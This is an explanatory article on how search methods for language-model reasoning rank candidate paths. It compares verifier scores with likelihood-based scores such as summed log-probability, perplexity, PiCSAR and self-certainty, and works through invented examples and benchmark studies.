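# Ranking reasoning paths in language-model search by verifier score and by likelihood

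## Searching over reasoning steps, and where the score comes in

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and it can write something different each time it runs on the same question. Search methods use this variation by having the model write several possible next steps of an argument, scoring each one, discarding most of them and continuing from the rest. Researchers use these methods mainly on problems that take many steps and have a checkable answer, especially in mathematics, where an early mistake can invalidate everything after it.

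The search chooses among reasoning paths entirely by their scores, which usually come from one of two sources. One is the model's own likelihood, the probability it assigns to the text. The other is a verifier, a model trained or prompted to judge whether reasoning is correct or will lead to a correct answer. A verifier takes work to build and more computing time to run, so likelihood would be more convenient if it ranked paths just as well. Whether it can depends on what the search needs from a score.

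### From tokens to the probability of a text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The random draw produces different texts to search among, whereas always taking the most probable token would produce the same text every time. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Raising it gives more variety and, past some point, worse reasoning.

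The probability of a whole text comes from the chain rule, which Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, put at the base of language modelling. Each token's probability, given everything before it, goes into one long product:

P(text | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × P(token 3 | question, tokens 1–2) × …

If a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36. A real solution has hundreds of tokens, which makes the product extremely small, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives the same ranking. For the three tokens above, the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. No term in the sum can be positive, so longer texts tend to get lower totals. People try to correct this bias by averaging over tokens.

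The likelihood measures how typical the text is of what the model writes after the question. The formula doesn't account for whether the text is true, so a mistake the model makes often will have a high likelihood.

The generator is the model that writes the reasoning. A step is the unit of text that the search adds each time, usually a line or a paragraph; *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses paragraphs. A trajectory is a chain of steps from the question to a final answer, and a prefix is an unfinished trajectory. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small mathematics model's trajectories on competition problems averaged 8.4 steps. A candidate is any prefix or trajectory that competes with others for the same question. Because a step is a sequence of tokens, the generator's likelihood is available for every prefix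 throughout the search, with no extra training.

### The procedures

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a score:

1. The generator writes N complete trajectories.
2. A scoring function gives each one a number.
3. The program returns the answer from the trajectory with the highest number.

The search can use any scoring function. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) describes the method with an unspecified function R, which could be a reward model, a voting scheme or a measure of the model's confidence. A different model from the one that wrote the text can compute the score.

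Self-consistency does without a score:

1. The generator writes N complete trajectories.
2. The program extracts the final answer from each.
3. It returns the most common answer.

Ideally, sound reasoning converges on one answer while errors lead to different ones, but a vote can need many samples. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, analyze a case with only two possible answers, where the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A plain majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If a score gave correct answers twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than 10 would be enough.

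Both methods waste computation by waiting until the reasoning is finished. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that the generator completes a solution even when its second line is already wrong, and that it may write the same correct opening repeatedly. If none of the N trajectories is correct, no score can select a correct one.

Step-level beam search moves the choice into the writing. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, give it roughly like this, with K candidates per round and b survivors:

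1. The generator writes K different first steps.
2. The scoring function rates each resulting prefix.
3. The program keeps the best b prefixes and deletes the others.
4. The generator writes K/b continuations of each survivor, which brings the number of candidates back to K.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until all b survivors have reached an answer. If the user wants a single answer, a final score or vote picks it.

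The experiments in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) use a search that keeps four prefixes and generates 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each, so each round ranks 16, 32 or 48 candidates.

Tree search adds the option of going back. According to Xiang and colleagues, any version of it can be built from two operations: stopping an attempt before it reaches an answer, and resuming from any earlier prefix that has a good score. The versions differ in the order they visit prefixes. Depth-first search follows one line to its end before trying another, breadth-first search advances all lines together, and Monte Carlo tree search divides its time between prefixes that have done well and ones it has barely tried. In principle, enough independent sampling would find any solution that these methods find, but tree search saves effort. Xiang and colleagues cite a nearly fourfold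 saving on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, though they call it a toy problem.

All these methods use the same loop: write candidates, score them, keep some, and repeat. Best-of-N runs the loop once, with a whole solution as the step. Ordinary beam search, which translation systems used long before anyone trained a verifier for reasoning, also follows this loop, and Xiao and Zhu describe the model's own probability as its implicit verifier. A researcher can therefore change the score and leave the rest of the search alone, as Dalal and colleagues did when they ran the same beam search with perplexity (a form of average likelihood) and then with a trained verifier. A search can also combine the two kinds of score. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm that ranks prefixes by summed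 log-probability and uses an external reward model only to choose among the finished responses.

### A small search by hand

Suppose we ask a language model what an 80-dollar shirt costs after a shop cuts the price by 25% and then raises the new price by 25%. The answer is 75 dollars, because the rise applies to a smaller price than the cut did. The search below keeps two prefixes and considers four candidates per round. The scores are invented, and each log-probability is the total for everything written so far.

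| First step | Log-probability | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|
| A. "A 25% cut and a 25% rise cancel out." | −3.0 | 0.10 |
| B. "The price first drops by 25 dollars, to 55." | −4.6 | 0.05 |
| C. "A quarter of 80 is 20, so the price drops to 60." | −4.1 | 0.90 |
| D. "Multiply 80 by 0.75 and then by 1.25." | −5.2 | 0.85 |

Ranking by likelihood keeps A and C, while ranking by verifier score keeps C and D. Each kept prefix then gets two continuations, and C gets the same two in both searches to keep the comparison fair. A dash marks a candidate that the search never generated because it had already deleted the prefix.

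| Second step | Log-probability | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|
| A1. "So the shirt costs 80 dollars." | −3.9 | – |
| A2. "The price is still 80 dollars." | −4.6 | – |
| C1. "A quarter of 60 is 15, so it now costs 75 dollars." | −6.1 | 0.93 |
| C2. "Adding the 20 back gives 80 dollars." | −6.5 | 0.08 |
| D1. "0.75 × 1.25 is 0.9375, so it costs 75 dollars." | – | 0.88 |
| D2. "0.75 × 1.25 is 1, so it costs 80 dollars." | – | 0.04 |

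The likelihood search ends with A1 and A2 and answers 80, while the verifier search ends with C1 and D1 and answers 75. The likelihood search still had the correct prefix, C, after the first round, but dropped it in the second because a short, familiar wrong sentence ranked above a longer correct calculation.

These numbers were chosen to favour the verifier. If its scores for A and D were swapped, the verifier search would also enter the second round with A and C, and the result would then depend on how the verifier scores "So the shirt costs 80 dollars".

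### Ranking within one question

In the example, the score only needed to rank C above A, two attempts at the same shirt question. The general difficulty of shirt questions is irrelevant to that choice, yet much of the evidence about whether a score "predicts correctness" mixes differences in difficulty between questions with differences between attempts at the same question.

Taubenfeld and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Every answer to an easy question gets a score of 0.95, and every answer to a hard one gets 0.05. The score is perfectly calibrated, since 95% of the answers scored 0.95 are correct, as are 5% of those scored 0.05. It would be useful for deciding which questions to hand to a human, but it is useless for search because all the candidates for any one question get the same score.

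To measure the ability that matters, they took every pair of answers to the same question in which one was right and the other wrong, and counted how often the right one had the higher score. Random scores would get 50%. They tested four scores on nine open models and four benchmarks, with 30 sampled answers per question. The best-calibrated score, which came from asking the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1, had a calibration error of 0.005 but ranked only 52.2% of the pairs correctly. The best ranking score was the probability the model gave to the token "1" when asked for that same rating, at 62.3%. Likelihood averaged over tokens had the worst calibration, with an error of 0.090, but was second best at ranking, at 59.0%.

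When they used the scores to weight votes, the gains depended on how well each score ranked answers, not how well calibrated it was. At ten samples per question, the best-calibrated score saved 10% of the samples that plain self-consistency would have needed, and the best-ranking one saved 46%. Still, even the best-ranking score put the right answer first in only 62.3% of the pairs.

The same confusion can arise when someone trains a verifier on prefixes, because almost any prefix for an easy problem is likely to lead to a correct answer. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, therefore score a prefix by the model's solve rate with the prefix minus its rate without it. A prefix that raises the rate from 20% to 50% scores 30 points, and one that leaves it at 90% scores zero. Within a single search with one solver, the subtraction doesn't change the ranking, because it lowers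 every candidate's score by the same amount. It matters in training, which mixes examples from many problems. Even after the subtraction, Zhou and colleagues did not trust the values to be comparable across problems, and trained on about 280,000 comparisons between prefixes of the same problem.

### Why unfinished reasoning is harder to rank

When a mathematics problem has a known solution, anyone can check the answer in a finished trajectory, but a prefix has no answer yet. Ideally, a search would judge a prefix by its continuation value, the probability that the generator reaches a correct answer from there. This value depends on the generator as well as the text. A hint that lets a weak model solve a problem may add little for a strong model that would have solved it anyway.

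One can estimate the continuation value directly by having the generator finish the prefix many times and counting successes. Doing this for every candidate in every round would take far more computation than the search itself, so Fadeeva and colleagues did it only on training data, with ten continuations per prefix, and trained a model to predict the result.

Checking whether each step is correct is not enough to judge a partial solution either. Fadeeva and colleagues point to steps that restate the problem or list its constraints. These steps contain nothing false, so a step-checking verifier may score them highly, but they do not advance the solution. Conversely, according to Zhou and colleagues, an incomplete or unorthodox prefix can contain the one idea that makes the rest easy.

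Beam search also discards prefixes permanently, so a correct trajectory has to survive every round, whereas in best-of-N it only has to win one comparison at the end. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping at least one good prefix, and the rounds are independent, the chance of still having one after ten rounds is about 60%. Taking the top few of many candidates also tends to select those whose scores are too high, and *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) argues that repeating the selection at every step amplifies these errors. Tree search can return to an earlier prefix, but it uses the same score to choose which one.

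He and colleagues' guarantees for search by likelihood assume that, at every length, the right prefix has a higher average log-probability than every rival. They also construct a case where this assumption fails and a beam search that keeps one prefix loses the best trajectory at least three times in four. Drawing more samples does not help, because the search is accurately measuring average log-probability, which is the wrong quantity to rank by in this case.

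Search can also fail when the value function is accurate. In one example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), the value function has no estimation error, but by the halfway point the search has discarded every candidate that starts with a particular token. It can then do much worse than a method that samples in proportion to reward. For a text of 20 tokens, this happens at any beam width up to 512. The example is artificial, but it shows that the pruning can be at fault as well as the score.

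In practice the score seems to be the larger problem. Yu and colleagues examined failed searches by two 7-billion-parameter models on school and competition mathematics, guided by a verifier that estimates continuation value. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the test, there was a round in which the generator wrote at least one usable prefix but the search kept none of them. Some of these prefixes may have been labelled usable by luck, because on the competition problems a prefix needed only one success in 16 sampled continuations to qualify.

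## Scores made from the model's own token probabilities

The likelihood search that gave 80 dollars as the shirt's price ranked prefixes by the sum of their token log-probabilities. A program can also divide this sum by length, score only the final answer, or use the probabilities of tokens the model did not pick. These scores all take little extra compute because the generator already calculates the probabilities as it writes. But they all sometimes rank wrong solutions above right ones, often for reasons that simple arithmetic can show.

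### The sum, the mean and perplexity

Let x be the question and y₁ … yₙ the n tokens of a candidate. Then:

- summed log-probability = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)
- mean log-probability = summed log-probability / n
- perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability)

The earlier three-token text, whose log-probabilities summed to −1.02, has a mean of −0.34 and a perplexity of 1.41. This means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.41 equally likely tokens at each step. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) point out in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that the mean and perplexity always pick the same candidate, since one falls exactly when the other rises. Choosing among these scores therefore means choosing between the sum and the mean.

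Here are three invented trajectories for one question. The log-probabilities are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

| Trajectory | Tokens | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | −0.15 | −30 |
| Wrong | 60 | −0.30 | −18 |
| Wrong, padded | 200 | −0.10 | −20.8 |

The sum ranks the short wrong trajectory above the correct one, even though the model gave each token in the wrong trajectory a lower probability. The mean ranks the correct trajectory above the wrong one.

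The third row adds 140 very predictable tokens, at −0.02 each, to the same wrong trajectory. These tokens might restate the question or repeat an earlier line. They lower the total log-probability by only 2.8 nats but raise the mean from −0.30 to about −0.10, so ranking by the mean now also favors the wrong trajectory.

Kang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that longer responses tended to have better perplexity. Perplexity also favoured responses that never reached an answer, often because the model kept repeating itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it improves a response's perplexity.

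Averaging also hides individual mistakes. Suppose a 200-token trajectory goes wrong at one token, to which the model gave a probability of 0.05. That token lowers the summed log-probability by 3.0 nats but the mean by only 0.015, and two correct solutions with different wording could easily differ by more than that. The sum shows the mistake more clearly, but at −0.15 nats per token, a correct solution that is 20 tokens longer is penalised just as much. Both scores would reflect the mistake even less if the model had given the wrong token a higher probability.

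### Scoring the answer separately

One way around dilution is to give the few tokens of the final answer a score of their own. Ong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, split the probability of a trajectory into its reasoning r and its answer a:

log P(r, a | x) = log P(r | x) + log P(a | r, x)

They call the first term reasoning confidence and the second answer confidence. The method is best-of-N, with each trajectory scored like this:

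1. The program adds up the log-probabilities of the reasoning tokens.
2. It extracts the answer, then gives the model the reasoning again with an instruction to output only the final answer, and reads off the log-probability of the extracted answer.
3. It adds the two numbers.

Step 2 includes the instruction because the model could otherwise continue the reasoning in many ways that don't state the answer straight away. The answer's probability would then partly depend on how the last sentence was worded.

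In one of the paper's examples, Judy reads 2 pages every 1.5 minutes, for 15 minutes a night over a week, and then reads another 100 pages. One solution divides 105 minutes by 1.5, forgets to multiply by 2, and answers 170 pages instead of 240. It is about as long as the correct solution and has a similar structure, but its answer confidence is lower, which lets the method reject it. But a wrong solution can also get high confidence, because clearly stating a wrong result makes that result easy to predict.

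Ong and colleagues tested three reasoning models, which write long solutions before answering, on seven benchmarks with six samples per question. PiCSAR beat self-consistency in 19 of the 21 comparisons. The largest gains were on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 47.8% to 61.1% on the 2024 questions and from 38.3% to 51.1% on the 2025 questions. The differences were mostly small on easier benchmarks, such as 80.4% against 80.6% for Qwen3-8B on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

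PiCSAR's gains over majority voting on AIME look less dramatic given how weak the vote was as a baseline. On the 2024 questions, a single solution from the same model was right 49.4% of the time, and voting over six did not improve on that. When six samples scatter over several answers, there is often no real majority, and Ong and colleagues broke ties at random. PiCSAR still did well in absolute terms, since no selection method could have exceeded 72.2%, the share of questions on which at least one of the six samples was correct.

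PiCSAR also came close to two trained reward models on MATH500. It averaged 64.5% across four generators, while the reward models averaged 65.0% and 65.7%.

It is less clear how much the split itself contributes, because the two terms have such different sizes. For Qwen3-8B in its long-reasoning mode on MATH500, reasoning confidence averaged −419 for correct solutions and −587 for incorrect ones. Answer confidence averaged −2.2 and −4.6. A gap of 168 nats swamps a gap of 2.4, so the answer term can only decide between solutions whose reasoning scores are close. The ablations fit this picture:

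| Score, 7-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning confidence, summed | 57.8% | 51.1% |
| Reasoning confidence, averaged over tokens | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| Answer confidence | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| PiCSAR, sum of both terms | 61.1% | 51.1% |

Most of the gain comes from the plain sum, which penalises length. The penalty seems to have helped because this model's wrong solutions were much longer than its correct ones, averaging 15,761 tokens against 5,651 on the 2025 questions. Part of that difference must come from hard questions, which produce solutions that are both longer and more often wrong. But a model that repeats itself when it can't solve a problem will also produce longer wrong solutions. The bias towards short text can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether a model's wrong solutions tend to be longer or shorter than its correct ones.

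Ong and colleagues recommend the unnormalised version as the default. On non-reasoning models, a variant that averages the reasoning term over tokens did better in 20 of 40 comparisons, so neither is clearly better.

### The answer's probability in a diffusion model

PiCSAR needs an extra query to get the answer's probability, because an ordinary language model only predicts the next token. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blank positions, fills them in over many rounds, and has a probability distribution for every blank in each round. Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reserved the last few positions for the answer, so they could read its probability at any stage of the reasoning. Their score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the known correct answer's tokens, given the reasoning so far.

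One study used the answer's log-probability to filter reasoning for training. The researchers took 1,419 grade-school word problems that the diffusion model LLaDA had got wrong, filled in the correct answers, and had the model write reasoning to fit. GPT-4o judged about 43% of the results to be correct. To score each piece of reasoning, the researchers revealed it token by token from the left and averaged the answer's log-probability over all the stages. The score separated the reasoning that GPT-4o accepted from the rest with an AUC of 0.74, meaning that a randomly chosen accepted piece outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 74% of the time.

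This is a decent filter, but a search could not use it because the score requires the correct answer in advance. Each problem also had only one piece of reasoning, so the 0.74 does not measure how well the score ranks several attempts at the same problem.

### Confidence from the whole distribution

All the scores so far use the probabilities of tokens that appear in the text. Kang and colleagues' self-certainty uses the whole distribution at each position. With V tokens in the vocabulary, it is

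self-certainty = −(1 / nV) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × p(j | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)),

where j runs over the entire vocabulary. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between a uniform distribution and the model's prediction. It is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model rules more of them out.

If the tokens in a four-token vocabulary have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the self-certainty at that position is 0.12. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 2.08. It stays at 2.08 even if the random draw picks one of the 0.01 tokens, which would lower the summed log-probability by 4.6 nats. An unlucky choice can lower self-certainty only at later positions, if the model's next-token probabilities become more even there. Kang and colleagues show an example in a solution to a quadratic equation that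 contains a mistake in its first step. The later steps get lower self-certainty than the equivalent steps in a correct solution, even though their calculations are flawless, while perplexity barely differs between the two.

In best-of-N tests on recent mathematics questions, self-certainty was the only measure compared whose results kept improving up to 64 samples. The others levelled off or got worse after 16. Self-certainty was also the only one that did not rise with response length.

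The same score can guide a search during generation. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) averages self-certainty over each sentence and tries to maximise this average. With budgets of two to eight samples, the method equalled or beat self-consistency in several, but not all, of the tests.

An average over the whole text still has the dilution problem, which is what Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, set out to fix. They start from a similar quantity for each token, computed from only the k most likely candidates:

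token confidence = −(1/k) × Σ log p(j), over the top k tokens

Token confidence is high when the model is sure of one token, because the runners-up then have tiny probabilities and the minus sign turns their large negative logarithms into large positive values. The method then averages token confidence over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens. A trajectory's score can be its lowest window average, the mean of its lowest tenth of window averages, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens. A window that long can detect a long stretch of low confidence but not a single bad token, whose effect it dilutes far more than the 200-token trajectory above did.

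The program uses the scores in a vote, where it can weight each trajectory by its confidence and can first discard the least confident ones. With 512 samples per question, weighting by average confidence alone never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points in 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Keeping only the most confident tenth, about 51 trajectories, had a much larger effect. Using the end-of-text score, it raised one 8-billion-parameter model from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT, another mathematics competition, but lowered the much larger GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9% on the same questions. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to the model being confident in wrong answers.

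The lowest-window score can also be used to stop a trajectory early, once the score of its current window falls below a threshold set from 16 complete trajectories. In the best case, this saved 84.7% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy.

The benefit may depend on having very many samples. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) retested scores of this kind with 128 trajectories per question. The scores changed the result of the vote only marginally unless the filter kept just the top 10% of trajectories, or about 13, and the filter worked less well than in the original tests.

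The lowest-window score also has a length bias, because a longer trajectory has more windows and so more chances for one of them to be low. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, measured this on 500 mathematics questions, with 16 trajectories each from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. As a trajectory for a competition problem grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest-window score fell by 0.74 on average. Shuffling the same token confidences into random order reduced the fall to 0.15. In the original order, confidence drifts slowly, so low values cluster and a long window does not average them out.

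Mallappa then compared correct and incorrect trajectories for the same question. These are the percentages of pairs that each score put in the right order:

| Score | Competition problems | Grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 58.5% | 62.5% |
| Shortest trajectory first | 71.5% | 63.6% |
| Lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 48.6% | 52.0% |

On these questions, the score gave no information about correctness beyond what a word count would have given. Only 31 of the competition problems had both correct and incorrect trajectories to compare, and Fu and colleagues' gains came from larger models on harder questions, so the result does not refute theirs. Still, anyone reporting a gain from confidence should check whether picking the shortest trajectory would have done as well.

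### One answer, many wordings

Rating one text at a time causes another distortion, which neither averaging nor windows can fix. Suppose the model can phrase the right answer in ten ways, each with probability 0.05, and a wrong answer in only one way, with probability 0.2. The model gives the right answer half the time and this wrong answer a fifth of the time, but the most likely single text is the wrong one. A search that always found the most likely text would therefore always return the wrong answer.

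What we want here is the total probability of each answer, over all the reasoning r that leads to it:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r, a | x)

There are far too many possible texts to sum their probabilities directly, but voting estimates the total by sampling. Of 40 trajectories, about 20 should give the right answer and 8 the wrong one. Voting counts only the final answer, whatever the wording, so all ten phrasings count towards the same answer.

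Voting only corrects for an answer's probability being split among several reasoning paths. If the wrong answer has a higher total probability than the right one, more samples make the vote more likely to choose it. Voting also needs answers that a program can match with each other, which rules out most essays and computer programs. It can't be used in the middle of a beam search, because there are no answers to count yet.

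Kang and colleagues' results show that counting how many responses share an answer can matter a lot. With 64 samples per question on competition problems, choosing the single response with the highest self-certainty gave 56.7% accuracy, and a plain majority vote gave 63.4%. Averaging self-certainty over the responses that share an answer, then picking the answer with the highest average, gave only 32.9%. Averaging ignores the count, so an answer that appeared once with an unusually high score can beat one that appeared 40 times.

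Kang and colleagues' best method is a weighted majority vote that ranks the N responses by self-certainty and gives the response at rank r a vote of (N − r + 1)ᵖ. At p = 0 this is a plain majority vote, and as p grows the top-ranked response dominates. The best setting they report for 64 samples, p = 1.2, reached 64.1%, less than a point above the plain vote. Self-certainty is not a likelihood, so this result does not directly test divided probability. They blame occasional responses with misleadingly high scores, which other responses would also outnumber in a vote.

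### What the likelihood of a prefix leaves out

A prefix's likelihood is the combined probability of every text that begins with it, whether that text ends well or badly. It contains no information about how that probability divides between right and wrong endings. The two parts separate neatly:

P(prefix, then a correct answer) = P(prefix) × continuation value

Likelihood search ranks by the first factor, but once a prefix exists, the second is what determines its chances.

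In the shirt example, "A 25% cut and a 25% rise cancel out" had a log-probability of −3.0, and "A quarter of 80 is 20, so the price drops to 60" had −4.1, so the first is about three times as likely. Suppose the model reaches the correct answer, 75 dollars, 5% of the time from the first prefix and 90% of the time from the second. Likelihood still ranks the second prefix lower, even though it leads to six times as many correct solutions overall after accounting for how much less often the model writes it.

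Horvitz and colleagues tested whether interrupting a model and asking for its answer can predict whether its solution will be correct. They gave grade-school problems to two ordinary models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, appended the words "The answer is" every five tokens, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer. Until late in the solution, this was a poor predictor of whether the model would end up right. The test covered only solutions that finished within 128 tokens, roughly half of them, so it does not show what happens in long reasoning. The diffusion model's answer probabilities were informative much earlier, and correlated with the final outcome better than the scores of a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, a verifier that rates individual steps. Both measurements of answer probability require knowing the correct answer. The diffusion model's uncertainty about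 its own answer, which can be measured without that knowledge, was only weakly related to success.

Ong and colleagues tracked a similar quantity, the log-probability of each solution's eventual answer, through long solutions by Qwen3-8B to AIME questions. In the solutions that PiCSAR ranked highest, it rose steadily from about −9.5 to about −0.5. In the lowest-ranked solutions, it fluctuated between −5 and −7 without settling. This calculation requires the final answer, so it can only be done once the solution is finished.

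## How well likelihood tracks correctness in practice

The worked examples show that likelihood can rank a wrong solution above a right one, but not how often this happens. Machine translation researchers encountered this problem long before anyone searched over reasoning paths.

### Wider search, worse translations

In older statistical translation systems, keeping more partial translations in the beam usually gave better results. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems on eight language pairs and found that quality almost always fell once the beam passed a certain width. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Wider beams found more probable translations, but these were often too short. Normalising the scores by length helped somewhat, but quality still dropped with the widest beams.

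Beam search can miss the most probable translation, so these tests could not show what a perfect search would return. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a perfect search in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Each added token lowers a text's log-probability, so their program could safely abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the most probable finished one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 sentences from English into German. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, the perfect search scored 2.1 and an ordinary beam search of width ten scored 30.3. The beam search's good results depended on missing the most probable translation, which it did for 57.7% of the sentences.

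Length explains most of this damage. On about half of the test sentences, dividing the score by length raised translation quality under perfect search from 27.2 to 36.4. But a beam of ten with no length correction reached 37.0 on the same sentences, so even with the correction, finding the top-scoring translation brought no gain.

These were small, specialised systems, and people now translate with large language models. Narrow beams still work well with these models. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that a beam of five gave consistently better translations than random sampling. But the most probable output can still be empty. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, and found that its most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for two versions further trained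 on instructions and answers.

### Four versions of the question

An empty translation is obviously wrong, but candidate reasoning paths are usually all fluent and complete, so the question is whether the likelier ones are more often right. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, ran the broadest test of this, on 14 open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. (The paper also gives the number as 12, but lists 14.) The largest have about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Half are base models, trained only to predict text, and half are post-trained models, which had further training to follow instructions and answer questions.

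Zenn and Geiping generated answers with eight methods that favour likely text. Four change how each token is chosen, by lowering the temperature or ruling out unlikely tokens. Beam search and best-of-N, scored by log-probability, look for the single most probable text. The last two sample from the power distribution, which favours texts that are likely as a whole.

The six benchmarks were MATH500, GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (academic subjects), HumanEval (programming), MedQA (medical exams) and IFEval (following instructions about things like format). Each supplied up to 500 prompts.

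With this material, "does likelihood go with correctness?" can mean four different things:

- **Across questions:** when one model answers many questions, are its likelier answers more often right?
- **Across settings:** if someone adjusts a method so that it produces likelier text, does accuracy rise?
- **Across methods:** are the methods that produce likelier text more accurate?
- **Within one question:** among several answers to the same question, are the likelier ones more often right?

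A search that ranks candidates depends on the last of these questions. The comparisons across settings and methods are relevant to whether searching harder for likely text is worthwhile.

### Across questions

For each model, method and benchmark, Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by log-probability into ten equal groups, then correlated each group's average log-probability with its share of correct answers. The correlation was close to perfect on MATH500 and weaker but mostly positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU. It differed little between methods.

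Grouping makes the relationship look stronger than it is, because averaging over 50 answers hides individual exceptions. Rank correlations on the ungrouped answers showed the same pattern but were less extreme.

Likelihood also carried some information across questions in other work. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) tested models on extracting answers from documents. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen wrong one 65% to 81% of the time, depending on the model and the documents. The same scores were nearly useless as probabilities of being right, with calibration errors of 0.49 to 0.72.

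On IFEval, likelihood and correctness were negatively correlated for base models, often strongly, and weakly positively correlated for post-trained models. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models had seen too few examples of people following instructions. If a prompt forbids commas, for example, a base model may still assign a higher likelihood to a normal reply with commas.

Zenn and Geiping also found that likelihood tracked correctness more closely where accuracy was higher. Across combinations of model, method and benchmark, accuracy correlated with the likelihood–correctness correlation at r = 0.66 for base models and r = 0.59 for post-trained ones. They conclude that a model learning from its own likeliest answers may need to be fairly good at the task already, or it will reinforce its mistakes. Likelihood is likewise more useful for search on tasks the model already does well.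 But the results cluster by benchmark, and there are only six benchmarks, so part of the trend could come from other differences between them.

All of this could be true even if likelihood only tracked how hard each question is, and not whether a solution is correct. Difficulty doesn't help in choosing between candidates for the same question.

### Across settings and methods

Most of the methods have a setting that controls how strongly they favour likely text. Changing this setting almost always made the text more likely, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose, and no method behaved the same way across models and benchmarks.

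When a program using best-of-N adds 24 answers to an initial 8, the likeliest of the 32 must be at least as likely as the likeliest of the 8, but it isn't guaranteed to be correct.

Zenn and Geiping compared methods against a baseline of plain sampling at a temperature of 0.25. They gave every other method the settings that had turned out best for it, an advantage nobody has in practice. Even so, no method reliably beat the baseline across the benchmarks. Sampling from the power distribution reliably produced likelier text, which was often more accurate on MATH500 but not consistently so on other benchmarks. Methods that adjust individual tokens often produced text that was less likely but more accurate.

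Beam search often did worse than the baseline on both measures. Zenn and Geiping used a beam width of at most three, so their results provide little evidence about wide beams. Their implementation also ranked by length-normalised probability and produced unusually long answers, which lowered the summed log-probability.

### Within one question

The comparison that matters most to a search is between answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping took 32 answers to each question from the baseline method and computed the rank correlation between likelihood and correctness separately for each question. The correlations were spread evenly around zero for both base and post-trained models. Only MATH500 had a positive average correlation. On the other five benchmarks, likelihood was, on average, almost no help in telling which of two answers was right.

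The correlation could average zero even if likelihood is a good guide to correctness on some questions and a bad one on others. It tended to be more positive on questions that the model usually got right, though with a lot of overlap. But with only 32 answers per question, chance alone would scatter the correlations by about 0.18 on either side of zero, so much of the spread may be noise. Sampling at a low temperature also yields answers that are all fairly likely, which leaves less variation in likelihood to correlate with correctness.

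The weak relationship also appears in voting. Zenn and Geiping found that weighting each vote by the answer's probability often did worse than plain self-consistency when they tested the Qwen3 models on MATH500, GPQA and MMLU.

Taubenfeld and colleagues got the opposite result. When they weighted votes by length-normalised probability, ten samples did as well as 14.6 samples with a plain vote. One likely reason is that they passed the scores through a softmax, a function that turns scores into weights that add up to 1, and tuned how sharply it separated high scores from low ones. Without that step, ten samples matched only 13.1 plain-vote samples. Raw sequence probabilities would give far more extreme weights. If the log-probabilities of two solutions differ by 10 nats, the more probable one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other and determines the result almost alone.

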